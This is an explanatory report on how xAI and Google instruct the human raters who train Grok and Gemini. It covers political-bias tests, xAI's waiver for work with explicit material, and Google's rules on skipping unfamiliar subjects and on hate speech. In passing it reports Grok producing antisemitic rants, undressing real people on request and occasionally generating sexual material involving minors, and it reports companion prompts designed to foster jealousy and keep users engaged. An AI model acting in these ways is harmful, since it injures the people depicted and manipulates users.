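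Musk favored the last explanation. On July 12 he wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). He promised that the next foundation model, the large pre-trained model under the chatbot, would be much better. He was describing a problem with the text Grok learned from, which tutors and prompt writers can only try to counteract afterwards.

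### Grok's answers in 2026

Results from later tests of Grok vary with the task. In June 2026 the Washington Post asked several models more than two dozen political questions and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The Post used its own short system prompt, so the results reflect the models more than the instructions xAI gives Grok on X.

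The left-only figures below come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The right-only figures come from *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal* (2026), an account of the test by The Western Journal, a conservative site. For Grok and GPT-5.5, the share of answers giving both sides is what remains after subtracting the left-only and right-only shares from the total.

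| Model | Left only | Both sides | Right only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 93% | 0% |

Grok gave more right-only answers than any other model, but it gave left-only answers slightly more often. If there were 30 questions, which would fit all the percentages, Grok took only the left's side 12 times and only the right's side 10 times. It also seldom presented both sides, which is more notable. The earlier Grok 4 had scored 96% on Anthropic's own test of even-handedness, one point behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"*. The Post's 30-word limit may explain some of the difference, since it left little room for a second side.

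Grok's position on trans rights was exclusively right-leaning and matched Musk's. The Decoder sees this as a sign that someone had deliberately adjusted the model on certain topics. Either tutors' ratings or selected training data could produce such a pattern. xAI had also laid off a third of its annotators before the 2026 models, and the rules may have changed by then.

Another tutor rule was against confirming a user's bias. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) offers a check on this rule through conversations about abortion between Grok and simulated users with different politics. In February 2026, Grok 3's average stance score was 9.24 with strongly liberal users and 5.05 with moderately liberal ones. In July, Grok 4.3's averages were 4.41 and 5.05. The newer model seems to adapt its position less to how liberal the user is, as the rule would require. But Grok took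 a position in fewer than a third of its replies to these users, a single AI model did the scoring, and the researchers had not planned the February conversations as part of a comparison.

Grok's model also writes Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI presents as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared the two sites' biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For nine in ten Republicans and about half of Democrats, the Grokipedia article read as though its author was more conservative than Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's articles on the most liberal politicians read as further left than Wikipedia's, and its articles on the most conservative politicians read as further right. Grokipedia did not give extra favorable treatment to Republicans whose races had attracted money from Musk's political action committee.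 This looks more like exaggeration of each politician's views than support for one party.

The most lopsided result came from a study by the research studio Convovo before the 2026 midterm elections. It covered nearly 500 races, and the researchers demanded that each model name one candidate to vote for. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The researchers used the API, but in the consumer apps both chatbots declined to choose when asked the same direct question.

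TechCrunch then asked Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, who led the study, to repeat 30 races with internet search switched off. Grok made no choice in 27 and picked Democrats in the other three, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*. GPT still picked the Democrat in 24. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference came from the model's parameters, while Grok's depended mostly on what it searched for and found. Grok's sources included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%.

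This makes it unlikely that tutors had simply trained Grok to prefer Republicans. They could still have influenced it less directly, because a model can learn from ratings which subjects to look up and which sources to rely on. Grok searched more often about immigration, taxes and crime, while GPT searched more about healthcare and abortion.

Hidden instructions could also have guided those searches. Each request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the researchers could neither read nor remove. In April 2026 Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts for its user-facing chatbots, so he evidently no longer counted xAI as doing so.

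## The waiver xAI gave its data team on sexual and violent material

In spring 2025, a few months after the rules on "woke" answers leaked, xAI sent a waiver about "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content" to its human data team, the department in charge of the tutors who trained Grok. The company warned that such content could traumatize them or cause "psychological stress", and asked them to pledge to work with it anyway.

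The Washington Post made the waiver public in February 2026, in Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin's investigation *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. The reporters obtained a copy, and two former employees confirmed receiving it, which is good evidence that the document is real. However, the Post quoted only short passages and did not say how many people signed. The reporters date the waiver to weeks before Musk officially left his government post in May 2025, so xAI probably sent it in April or early May.

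Other outlets disagree about whether workers had to sign the waiver. *Elon Musk impulsó el contenido sexual en su IA para ganar usuarios* (2026), a summary of the Post's story in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, says xAI required them to sign. The Independent's *Inside Grok's pivot to porn* says only that the company allegedly asked some of them to. The Post's wording is closer to the Independent's. None of the three describes what happened to anyone who refused.

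"Waiver" may also not be quite the right word. A person who signs a waiver normally gives up a right, such as the right to sue an employer. The published passages contain a warning and a request for consent, but no sentence in which a worker gives up a right.

### The work that followed

A manager told Siddiqui and colleagues that the team suddenly had to deal with a stream of sexual audio over the next few months, including lewd conversations between people in Teslas and the car's chatbot and other users' sexual exchanges with Grok. The team was training Grok to take part in such exchanges. Another employee, who worked on Grok's speech recognition, said the team regularly trained it on explicit conversations and sometimes on depictions of sexual violence.

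A worker on the image generator said that labeling AI-made nude images of people was allowed by then. From spring 2025, this person often saw requests for Grok to "undress" someone and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. The figure is rough because it is based only on the requests that reached this worker.

Business Insider had already reported some of this in September 2025, in *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* (2025), which drew on interviews with more than 30 current and former xAI workers. Twelve of them said they had encountered explicit material, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* (2025). That share, roughly 40%, can't be generalized to all tutors, because people with disturbing experiences have more reason to talk to a reporter.

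Many of the workers' stories came from Project Rabbit, a program to improve Grok's spoken conversation. Workers transcribed users' chats, and one compared the job to listening to "audio porn". The project had one branch for adult themes, also called Rabbit, and another, Fluffy, to teach Grok to talk with children. Workers also had to read semi-pornographic scripts, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI faced internal controversy over ‘Project Rabbit’* (2025).

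The order of events is unclear. Storyboard18 says xAI paused Project Rabbit in spring 2025, resumed it after releasing Grok's "sexy" and "unhinged" modes, and ended it in August. But some users had both modes by late February, so the article may be referring to a wider release. If explicit chats reached the project before the pause, some workers may have heard them before they saw the waiver, in which case xAI was asking for consent to work that had already begun.

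Siddiqui and colleagues report that human resources also sent the data team a note telling them to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit material. Three of their sources said xAI had originally advised workers on several teams to skip sexual and other sensitive content, so that Grok would not learn to make it. Two said the company had changed this practice by summer 2025.

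We can learn more about Grok's training from the end of the skipping rule than from the waiver. xAI gets no transcript, label or rating from an explicit conversation that a worker skips, but it can train on one that the worker processes. xAI evidently understood this, since it was the reported reason for the old rule. Still, a worker who no longer skips an explicit answer might score it high or low.

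### A labor document and a scoring rule

The waiver is a labor document about what an employee may have to see and the risks of the job. A tutor could sign it and still not know how to rate an explicit answer. By contrast, xAI's instruction to look for "woke ideology" was a scoring rule, at least in outline, because a tutor who followed it would mark some answers down.

Suppose an adult asks Grok for a sexual role-play that includes violent threats. One answer declines and offers to write a love story instead, and another plays along. A company building a chatbot for schools would want its tutors to prefer the refusal, while one building an erotic companion would probably want them to prefer the role-play. Tutors at both companies would have to read the request and both answers, so both employers would have good reason to warn them beforehand.

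According to workers' accounts, xAI exposed them to some material it did not want Grok to produce, so what they saw does not by itself show what the company wanted. Some users asked for sexual images of children, and in rare cases Grok generated sexual material involving minors. xAI told workers to flag and isolate this material so that it would not influence later training, according to Storyboard18.

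The other tasks vary in how much they reveal:

| Reported task | What Grok could learn from it | What it suggests about xAI's aims |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing explicit conversations | To recognize what users are saying | Little, since a chatbot must understand a request even to refuse it |
| Labeling nude images | To tell nude images from other images | Little, since the labels could help it produce such images or block them |
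| Reading semi-pornographic scripts | Possibly how to speak such lines | Probably that xAI wanted Grok to say similar things |
| Training Grok to take part in sexual exchanges | To continue them | That xAI wanted Grok to take part |
| Isolating sexual material involving children | Nothing, if the material stays out of training | That xAI did not want Grok to produce it |

The manager's statement about training Grok to take part in sexual exchanges is therefore the most useful evidence, because it gives a purpose for the work, which the quoted parts of the waiver do not. But it comes from one anonymous person and leaves out most of what a tutor would need to know, such as how explicit Grok should be, whether it should ever start a sexual exchange, and when violence should make it stop.

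### Time spent with Grok

Workers also described pressure to keep people talking to Grok. After Musk left government, he spent much of his time at xAI and repeatedly promoted a measure called "user active seconds" in meetings, which tracked how long people conversed with the chatbot. Siddiqui and colleagues cite two people for this.

A company can use such a measure to choose which features to release without changing how tutors score answers. It could also tell tutors to prefer answers that invite a reply, or train the chatbot directly on the length of users' conversations. None of the accounts reports that xAI did either. Tutors looking for longer conversations might reward a needless question at the end of an answer, which they would mark down if they were looking for accuracy.

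The clearest evidence that xAI wanted its chatbots to hold users' attention is its instructions to its AI companions, animated characters that run on Grok. The Post obtained the instructions from the source code of Grok's website and verified them. xAI told a companion named Ani to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION", to be extremely jealous, and to be "always a little horny". It told another to offer a fun question or a random story if the conversation stalled. MediaPost's *Musk Reportedly Used Employees' Biometric Data To Train xAI Companion*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, adds that xAI expected Ani to "be explicit and initiate".

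These instructions work like a system prompt, so they do not prove that tutors worked under the same rules. But they make it harder to believe that xAI collected all this sexual material only to block it, because a model that had learned from its tutors to refuse every sexual request would probably have played Ani badly.

xAI also had a commercial reason to make Grok good at this. The technology writer John Gruber (2026) quotes a June 2026 press report in which two recent xAI employees estimated that well over half of Grok's traffic came from pornographic images and videos, adult role-play and similar uses. Their estimate describes a later period, after xAI had added several sexual features, so it can't show what the company expected when it wrote the waiver.

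### The waiver beside xAI's products and public rules

xAI had already released a sexual product when some employees took the waiver as a sign that the company was heading in a new direction. By late February 2025, Grok had a "Sexy" voice mode labeled 18+, according to TechRadar's *Grok 3’s voice mode is unhinged, and that’s the point*. AIN's *xAI releases an 'unhinged' voice mode for Grok 3* (2025) reports that the new voices were for paying subscribers and that one of them could act out sexual scenarios.

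The more prominent features came after the waiver. xAI released the companions Ani and Rudy in mid-July, and DESIblitz reported that they could handle "NSFW modes", meaning modes for sexual or otherwise explicit content. In early August, the company added a "Spicy" setting to its image and video generator. PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) covered it when only some users had access. By August 7 it was free to everyone, according to the Consumer Federation of America's request for an investigation (2025).

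The waiver came about two months after the sexual voice mode and two or three months before Ani. xAI may have needed it for the existing product, for the companions or for both. The company was planning the companions by then. MediaPost reports that company lawyer Lily Lim told employees at a staff meeting in April that xAI was developing avatars and needed their biometric data to teach the characters to act and look human.

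Most of those who gave their data were tutors. They signed a form that let xAI recreate and distribute their likenesses permanently. A week after the meeting, the company told its tutors that it expected them to "actively participate in gathering or providing data". Like the waiver, the form was a labor document, but the employees at the meeting at least heard what product the data was for. The company's message suggests that a tutor who received the waiver that spring might not have felt free to refuse.

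xAI's public documents gave users some information about Grok's sexual content. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which took effect on January 2, barred users from making pornographic likenesses of people and from sexualizing children, but did not mention sexual stories about fictional adults. Diffchecker's *xAI Terms of Service Diff*, which compares two versions, shows that the terms of service from the same day warned that Grok might produce "sexual situations, or violence". The *Terms of Service* (2025) that xAI issued on April 7, around the time of the waiver, kept a similar warning.

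In early 2025, xAI wrote in its public terms that answers in Grok's "Unhinged Mode" were "intended to be objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive", and required users to agree to such material before turning the mode on. It later asked its staff for much the same consent, but the quoted parts of the waiver, unlike the public terms, do not describe how Grok was supposed to behave.

The public documents revealed much less about training. In its April terms, xAI assured users that it had taken measures to limit "undesirable training data and outputs". Advising workers to skip sexual material would have been one such measure, but xAI had reportedly stopped doing so by summer. Users could not tell from the April terms whether xAI still considered sexual conversations undesirable training data.

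Those terms did allow a "limited number" of authorized staff to review conversations to improve the model, but a person flirting with Ani was unlikely to be thinking about that. Workers thought that users had no idea anyone was listening, according to Tangermann in *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users*.

Instructions that xAI had published for Grok, last updated about two months earlier, drew attention in January 2026. They set "no restrictions" on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes, according to Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”*. Unlike the waiver, they address the invented role-play request above, because they allow Grok to continue if the scene is fictional and everyone in it is an adult. The tutors' scoring rules may have matched these instructions, but no published document shows that they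 did.

xAI's use policy also banned pornographic likenesses, leaving users responsible for complying, but the worker quoted earlier saw Grok's image generator fulfill most requests to undress people. By August 2026 the company, now calling itself SpaceXSI, had made the ban explicit in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons".

Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's detailed request for comment, and Storyboard18 reported no official response to the earlier allegations about Project Rabbit. In early 2026 California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission began investigating Grok's sexualized images. That November two Democratic attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over the same issue, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*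 (2026).

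## Google's rule that Gemini raters may not skip unfamiliar subjects

In December 2024 TechCrunch, which had seen internal guidance for raters at GlobalLogic, reported that Google had stopped letting Gemini's raters skip questions they weren't qualified to judge. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a rater with no scientific background, who could previously skip a niche question about cardiology but now had to score Gemini's answer.

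Google's rule changed who judged Gemini's answers, and so how reliable those judgments were. Unlike xAI's instruction to look for "woke ideology", it did not favor any particular kind of answer.

### The old and new wording

The quotations below come from Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which took them from TechCrunch.

| | Earlier rule | Rule from December 2024 |
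|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Raters without "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" should "please skip this task" | "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge" |
| What the rater submits | Nothing | Ratings for "the parts of the prompt you understand", with a note about the missing knowledge |

Google allowed two exceptions. Raters could still skip a task if a large part of it was missing, such as the full prompt or answer, or if it contained harmful content that they could evaluate only after signing special consent forms.

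GlobalLogic told its raters that the new rule came from Google, according to Techzine. When journalists asked about it, Google defended the wording and did not blame its contractor. That makes the rule better evidence of Google's own wishes than most leaked instructions from an outside firm.

The earlier rule relied on raters to recognize their own limits. This works well for coding and math, the two examples in the guidance, because people who can't read Python usually know they can't. Raters' limits are harder for them to recognize in medicine, since almost everyone has opinions about back pain or vitamins. A confident rater might have scored medical answers for months without thinking that the rule applied.

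One contractor objected to the change in an internal message, saying they had thought skipping was meant "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". Some of the super raters, a team Google began building in 2023, were better qualified. But Goreja (2025) reports in *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* that the team included writers, teachers and people from creative fields, so a cardiology question could still have gone to someone with no medical training.

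The contractor was also guessing about what happened to a skipped task. If the software offered it to the next available rater, the old rule could have backfired, because raters who knew their limits would have kept skipping the task until it reached someone who overestimated their own knowledge and rated it.

### Google's reply

After the first reports appeared, Shira McNamara replied to TechCrunch for Google. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) prints her reply. She said that raters do many kinds of work across Google's products and judge an answer's style, format and other qualities as well as its content. She also said that ratings help measure performance in aggregate but do not directly affect Google's algorithms.

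A spokesperson also told Engadget that the new wording would not necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, because Google was asking raters to score only the parts they understood. For instance, a rater might comment on an answer's formatting without knowing the subject.

Google's rule had some merit. Most people who ask a chatbot about their health are not doctors, and a cardiologist might approve an accurate answer that no patient could follow. Under the old rule, Google lost lay raters' opinions on whether answers were clear to them.

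But the contractor had complained about accuracy, and Google did not say who would check the facts if lay raters judged only the presentation. The company pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) that it had released that week. FACTS Grounding measures whether an answer is accurate "with respect to given inputs" and detailed enough to be useful. It can detect when a chatbot misreports a leaflet the user has supplied, but it is much less useful for a medical question with no document attached.

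Google also did not say what it did with the notes, and whether the rule lowered the quality of its ratings depends largely on that. Its engineers could have ignored accuracy scores from raters who admitted they didn't know the subject, or sent those answers to a specialist. The rule would then have been an improvement, because Google would have gained opinions about style without relying on uninformed ones about facts. If nobody read the notes, the company would have mixed guesses with informed judgments.

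In August 2020, Google was already denying that its search raters' scores directly affected rankings. The claim was fairly clear for search, where it meant that a rater's low score for a web page would not push that page down the results.

A company can truthfully deny that rater scores directly affect its systems and still train a system on them. According to Hobo Web, a search-marketing blog, a court document in the US antitrust case against Google shows that the company used aggregated rater scores to train RankEmbed, one of its ranking models. The blog presents this as a departure from Google's public position, but Google had denied only a direct effect. Such a denial likewise doesn't rule out using ratings to train Gemini's reward model.

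### The 2023 guidance for Bard

People without medical training were judging medical answers for Google well before December 2024. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) reported on the instructions for raters of Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini, using accounts from six contract workers and documents that some of them shared. The raters, employed by outside companies such as Appen, had to assess answers about everything from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise in them.

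Google asked raters to judge whether an answer was helpful, using six-point guidelines covering qualities such as specificity, freshness and coherence. They also had to make sure that it did not contain "inaccurate, deceptive, or misleading information". They could rely on their own knowledge or a quick web search, and Google told them, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check".

Alba specifies that this sentence was about rating helpfulness. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* omits that qualification, which makes the instruction sound like general permission not to check facts. Google may have had other raters check them. Still, an answer about medicine can hardly be helpful if it is wrong, so raters could not entirely separate helpfulness from accuracy.

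The guidance includes an example of an error Google was prepared to accept. In reply to "Who is Michael Jackson?", the chatbot said his film *Moonwalker* came out in 1983. It came out in 1988, but Google told raters that the mistake was "minor in the context of answering the question".

That was sensible advice for a short biography, but Alex Hanna, a former Google AI ethicist, found it troubling because users could come to trust details that only looked correct. Her concern is more serious for a drug dose than for the year of a film, because a patient who takes five times the right amount might be harmed.

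Alba describes another example in Google's guidance, about evidence a rater could use to determine the right dosages of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Popular Science says that raters had to judge Bard's own dosage recommendations. Alba's description is safer to rely on because it comes from the outlet that obtained the documents.

A layperson can do some of this work well. In one task that Popular Science describes, raters received a user's question, the chatbot's answer, and several sentences with their sources. Google warned them that the chatbot might misrepresent a source or add information that wasn't in it. Anyone who reads carefully can compare a sentence about lisinopril with the page it cites, but judging whether the page is reliable or whether its advice suits a particular patient takes more knowledge.

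In 2023 Google defended its ratings much as it would the following year. It said that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been training the chatbot for tone or presentation. It also said that the ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models", but that a sliding scale produced "more precise feedback to improve these models", so by its own account it was using the ratings to change the chatbot.

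The Bard raters could communicate with Google only through a comments box on each task, and they did not know where their feedback went. GlobalLogic's raters may have been just as unsure in December 2024 about who, if anyone, would read their notes.

It isn't clear that Bard's raters were ever allowed to skip unfamiliar subjects. They worked for different contractors, and Google may have first allowed skipping after the complaints of 2023. If so, it withdrew that permission within about 18 months. It is equally possible that GlobalLogic's raters were allowed to skip from the start.

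### One medical question under both rules

The effect of the change is easier to see in an invented example. A user writes, "I've just started taking lisinopril for my blood pressure. Can I keep taking my potassium supplement?" Gemini produces two answers:

- Reassuring answer: "Yes. Potassium helps to lower blood pressure, so the two work well together."
- Cautious answer: "Ask your doctor or pharmacist before you take any more. Lisinopril can raise the potassium in your blood, and a supplement could push it high enough to disturb your heartbeat."

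The cautious answer is right. The reassuring one is dangerous but persuasive, partly because it starts from the fact that potassium tends to lower blood pressure.

| What the rater has to judge | Can a layperson judge it? |
|---|---|
| Does the answer address the question? | Yes, and both answers do |
| Is it easy to understand? | Yes, and both answers are |
| Does the reasoning sound coherent? | Yes, but it does in both answers |
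| Does lisinopril raise potassium? | Only after looking it up |
| How dangerous is the supplement for this user? | No, because it depends on the user's kidneys and other medicines |

Under the old rule, a rater who knew nothing about blood pressure drugs would skip the task. Google would learn nothing from that person about either answer, including whether a patient could understand it. The task might then go to a pharmacist or to another layperson.

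Under the new rule, the rater must score the parts a layperson can judge. Both answers do well on those, and the reassuring one may score slightly higher because it is shorter and gives the user a plain yes. The rater then adds a note saying they have no medical knowledge.

The rule's effect depends on the rating form. If raters score clarity and accuracy separately and can leave accuracy blank, their ratings are useful and do little harm. If they can only choose which answer is better overall, a rater's preference for a short, friendly reply counts as a vote for dangerous advice. The published parts of the rule do not describe the form. OpenAI collected both overall scores and rankings for InstructGPT, so an overall judgment would not be unusual.

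A conscientious rater could avoid the mistake by searching the web for "lisinopril" and "potassium". Warnings about the combination are easy to find, and the rater would then prefer the cautious answer. The best argument for having laypeople rate medical questions is that many of these questions require patient searching more than a medical degree.

Now the user adds, "My doctor prescribed the potassium because my water pill had lowered it too much." The doctor may have intended the combination and may be checking the user's blood regularly. The best answer would tell the user to contact the doctor before changing anything and to make sure the doctor knows about both drugs. Telling the user to "Stop taking the potassium immediately" would be worse, because low blood potassium can also disturb the heartbeat.

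A rater who has just read a page of warnings might well prefer the instruction to stop, and would also feel well informed and see no reason to add a note. With Google's notes, raters could flag only the gaps they knew they had. The old rule had the same weakness, because a rater who felt sure of the subject would not have skipped the task either.

### What raters have reported since

Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* cites a September 2025 Guardian report that raters with no special expertise were verifying answers about architecture, astrophysics and medicine. One rater said her employer pressed her to work faster while she was training the chatbot on subjects such as chemotherapy for bladder cancer.

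If these accounts are accurate, some raters were doing the fact-checking that Google's explanation had played down, such as verifying an answer about chemotherapy, and not just checking formatting. However, the accounts do not mention the December 2024 wording, so these raters may have been working on other projects under different rules.

Rachel Sawyer, a generalist rater in 2024, told the Guardian that she had to work with distressing content without warning and had not signed a consent form during onboarding. Google's exception for harmful content relied on such forms, so it would have been little use to raters who didn't know about them.

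Many of the raters GlobalLogic dismissed in August 2025 were super raters, according to Sakshi Post's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors*. Their dismissal left fewer people to handle specialist questions, regardless of the rule on skipping.

The raters also described their work differently from Google. Alex, a generalist at GlobalLogic, compared raters to lifeguards on a beach and said that engineers would not have time to get the feedback they needed for the chatbot. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) reports that the Alphabet Workers Union, in its labor complaint, likewise said GlobalLogic's employees did training as well as rating for Google's AI products. Raters can't see what engineers do with their scores, so these descriptions don't disprove Google's account, but few raters seem to have thought their work was only measurement.

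The survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity suggests that data workers often lacked time for a quick web search. Among those who had an estimated time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the work accurately.

SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* reports that a later Guardian article quoted AI workers who had also assessed medical answers they weren't qualified to judge. Not all such complaints can be tied to Google, since the SlashGear writer had done similar work for outside firms and never knew which company's AI it was for.

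The Guardian separately found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, had given wrong answers about liver function tests. People with serious liver problems could have concluded that they were healthy. Google removed the summaries for those questions. Nothing connects the errors to a particular rating, but a layperson could easily have rated those summaries highly for clarity without noticing that they were wrong.

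## Other reported rules for Gemini raters: rival models, harmful language and time limits

About a week after TechCrunch reported that Gemini's raters could no longer skip unfamiliar subjects, it reported that Google was having them compare Gemini's answers with those of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. In September 2025 the Guardian reported that raters' rules on hate speech had become looser, and WIRED reported that more than 200 raters had lost their jobs.

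Raters also described tight deadlines. These affect every other rule, because a rater who has no time to apply an instruction will use a quicker way to judge.

### Gemini against Claude

Raters had up to 30 minutes per prompt to decide whether Gemini or Claude gave the better answer, according to Techzine's *Google uses Anthropic’s Claude to improve Gemini AI*. They scored each answer on several criteria, including truthfulness and comprehensiveness. Digital Watch's *Google tests Gemini AI against Anthropic’s Claude* also lists verbosity as a criterion.

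These criteria can conflict. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg. One answer gives seven minutes for a soft yolk and eleven for a firm one, and another gives the same times and adds a paragraph about altitude, egg size and cold water. A rater could prefer the second answer because it is more comprehensive or mark it down as verbose. Neither outlet reports how Google weighted the criteria, so it is unclear whether the company wanted Gemini's answers to be longer or shorter.

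The raters seem to have worked out which competitor they were judging. They began to notice mentions of Claude on Google's internal platform for comparing models, and one answer read, "I am Claude, created by Anthropic." Researchers who compare chatbots often hide the names because a person who works on one of them may unintentionally favor it or judge it more harshly, but this precaution fails when an answer names its own model.

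Raters also noticed that Claude was more cautious. One wrote in an internal chat that Claude's safety settings were the strictest. In another case, Claude refused a prompt that Gemini answered with material involving nudity and bondage. A rater considered Gemini's answer a serious breach.

A refusal does well on some of the reported criteria because it is short and contains no false statements, but it does as badly as possible on completeness. A rater who used only those criteria might have preferred Gemini's answer, so the rater who objected to it was evidently also applying a safety standard. A chatbot that refused everything would never commit a safety breach, but it would be useless. Without the prompt, we can't tell whether Claude was right to refuse.

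The comparisons also raised the question of whether Google had Anthropic's permission. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model without its approval. Google, a major investor in Anthropic, would not confirm that it had permission, and Anthropic declined to comment. Shira McNamara, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, said that Google compares models' outputs "as part of our evaluation process", but called any suggestion that it had used Anthropic's models to train Gemini "inaccurate".

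Her denial is firmer than Google's usual statement about ratings, because she did not limit it to direct effects. The Decoder's *Google pits its Gemini AI against Anthropic's Claude in internal benchmarking tests* summarizes her as denying that Google uses Claude to "directly improve" Gemini, but the statement Techzine quotes does not include the word "directly".

For the denial to be true, Google would have to avoid training Gemini's reward model on these comparisons. If that model learned from raters who preferred Claude's refusals, it would score similar refusals higher, and Gemini would pick up some of Claude's caution without copying its text. Google's engineers could still read the results, conclude that Gemini was too permissive and write stricter rules for Gemini's training data. That would be consistent with McNamara's statement, and The Decoder notes that AI companies regularly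 compare their models with competitors'.

### The hate speech rule

The hate speech rule is much less well documented. The table of contents in daily.dev's *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart* lists a section of the Guardian's article headed "Loosening the guardrails on hate speech". The only detail comes from AllMind's digest of the article for investors, which has the same title as daily.dev's page and appears to be machine-written. According to AllMind, internal guidelines allowed Gemini to repeat hate speech, explicit material and misinformation that a user had introduced. AllMind dates the change to April 2024, but no other account cited here confirms that date.

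Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google’s AI Is Being Trained by an Army* covers the same Guardian article at greater length and does not mention the rule. The change probably did concern repetition, since a digest is unlikely to get such a specific detail wrong, but its exact wording and limits remain unknown.

A rule that lets Gemini repeat a user's words has a sensible purpose. For example, the moderator of a gardening forum might paste in a message that contains an ethnic slur and ask which of the forum's rules it breaks. Gemini could then quote the slur and explain what it means. If it could never use a slur, it would have to write around the word, which would make the explanation harder to follow and protect nobody, because the moderator has already read it.

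Generating hate speech is different because it gives the user abuse they did not have before, as when someone asks for an insult about a neighbor's nationality and Gemini supplies a slur.

A language model produces an answer one word or piece of a word at a time whether it is copying from the prompt or composing, so nothing in the way it works separates the two. Raters have to tell them apart by reading the prompt and the answer together, and some requests make that difficult. The requests below are invented, and all concern the same hateful message.

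| What the user asks Gemini to do with the message | Repeating or generating? |
|---|---|
| Explain which forum rule it breaks | Repeating |
| Translate it for a police report | Mostly repeating, though Gemini has to choose the foreign slur |
| Correct the spelling | Repeating, but the message may now be ready to send |
| Make it rhyme | Generating, although the idea came from the user |
| Write three more like it | Generating |

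The spelling request shows why repetition can be harmful. A rule based only on where the words came from would allow the request. Adding the user's purpose to the rule might change that, but raters seldom know what a user plans to do with an answer.

Misinformation is an even harder case than slurs, which Gemini can quote without endorsing. If a user writes, "Vaccines cause autism, so help me write to my daughter's school," and Gemini writes the letter, it repeats the user's claim and makes it more persuasive. That would be hard to reconcile with truthfulness, which raters had to score when comparing Gemini with Claude. Google may have had raters judge safety and truthfulness separately, so that the letter could pass on safety but fail on truthfulness.

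Automated moderation systems also differ in how they handle such language. The researchers Fasching and Lelkes gave several of them sentences that used a slur while praising the group it insults. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a moderation tool from Mistral treated the slur as harmful anyway, while other systems seemed to go by the overall sentiment, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent Detecting Hate Speech*. Judging the context gets more cases right than looking for forbidden words, but it takes longer and is harder to do consistently. If AllMind is correct, Google moved its raters toward judging the context.

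AllMind calls the change "a stark departure from stated safety commitments". That seems too harsh for a rule limited to repetition. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* describe what Gemini "should not generate", which could be read as either including or excluding repetition.

The change may have applied to a filter rather than to the chatbot's own answers. Fraizer reports that Rachel Sawyer, a rater, worked on a project that trained Google's AI to filter out hateful and violent content, including sexual abuse of children. A filter is often a separate program that blocks an answer before the user sees it, so a looser rule could have changed what Gemini wrote, what the filter let through or both.

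Sawyer eventually received a waiver acknowledging that the work could harm her mental health. She decided not to sign it, and GlobalLogic seems not to have pursued the matter, but her working conditions stayed the same.

### Deadlines and the 97% target

The time allowed for a task fell from 30 minutes to as little as 10, according to AllMind, and managers told raters to "just get the numbers done". TechCrunch had reported the same 30-minute limit for the Claude comparisons, which gives that figure some support. At 10 minutes per task, a rater could finish 48 tasks in eight hours instead of 16, though some of the shorter tasks may have been easier.

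Other accounts agree that raters felt rushed. Raters described strict time limits that put speed ahead of quality, according to Allwork.Space's *Hundreds Of Google AI Workers Fired As Company Clamps Down On Organizing* (2025), a summary of WIRED's article. Tangermann adds that guidelines changed rapidly. SlashGear quotes an AI worker who complained of "vague or incomplete instructions" and unrealistic deadlines, but that person may not have worked on a Google product.

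Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic also expected its content moderators to be right 97% of the time and forbade them to ask each other too many questions. At 48 tasks a day, the 97% target would allow fewer than two mistakes daily.

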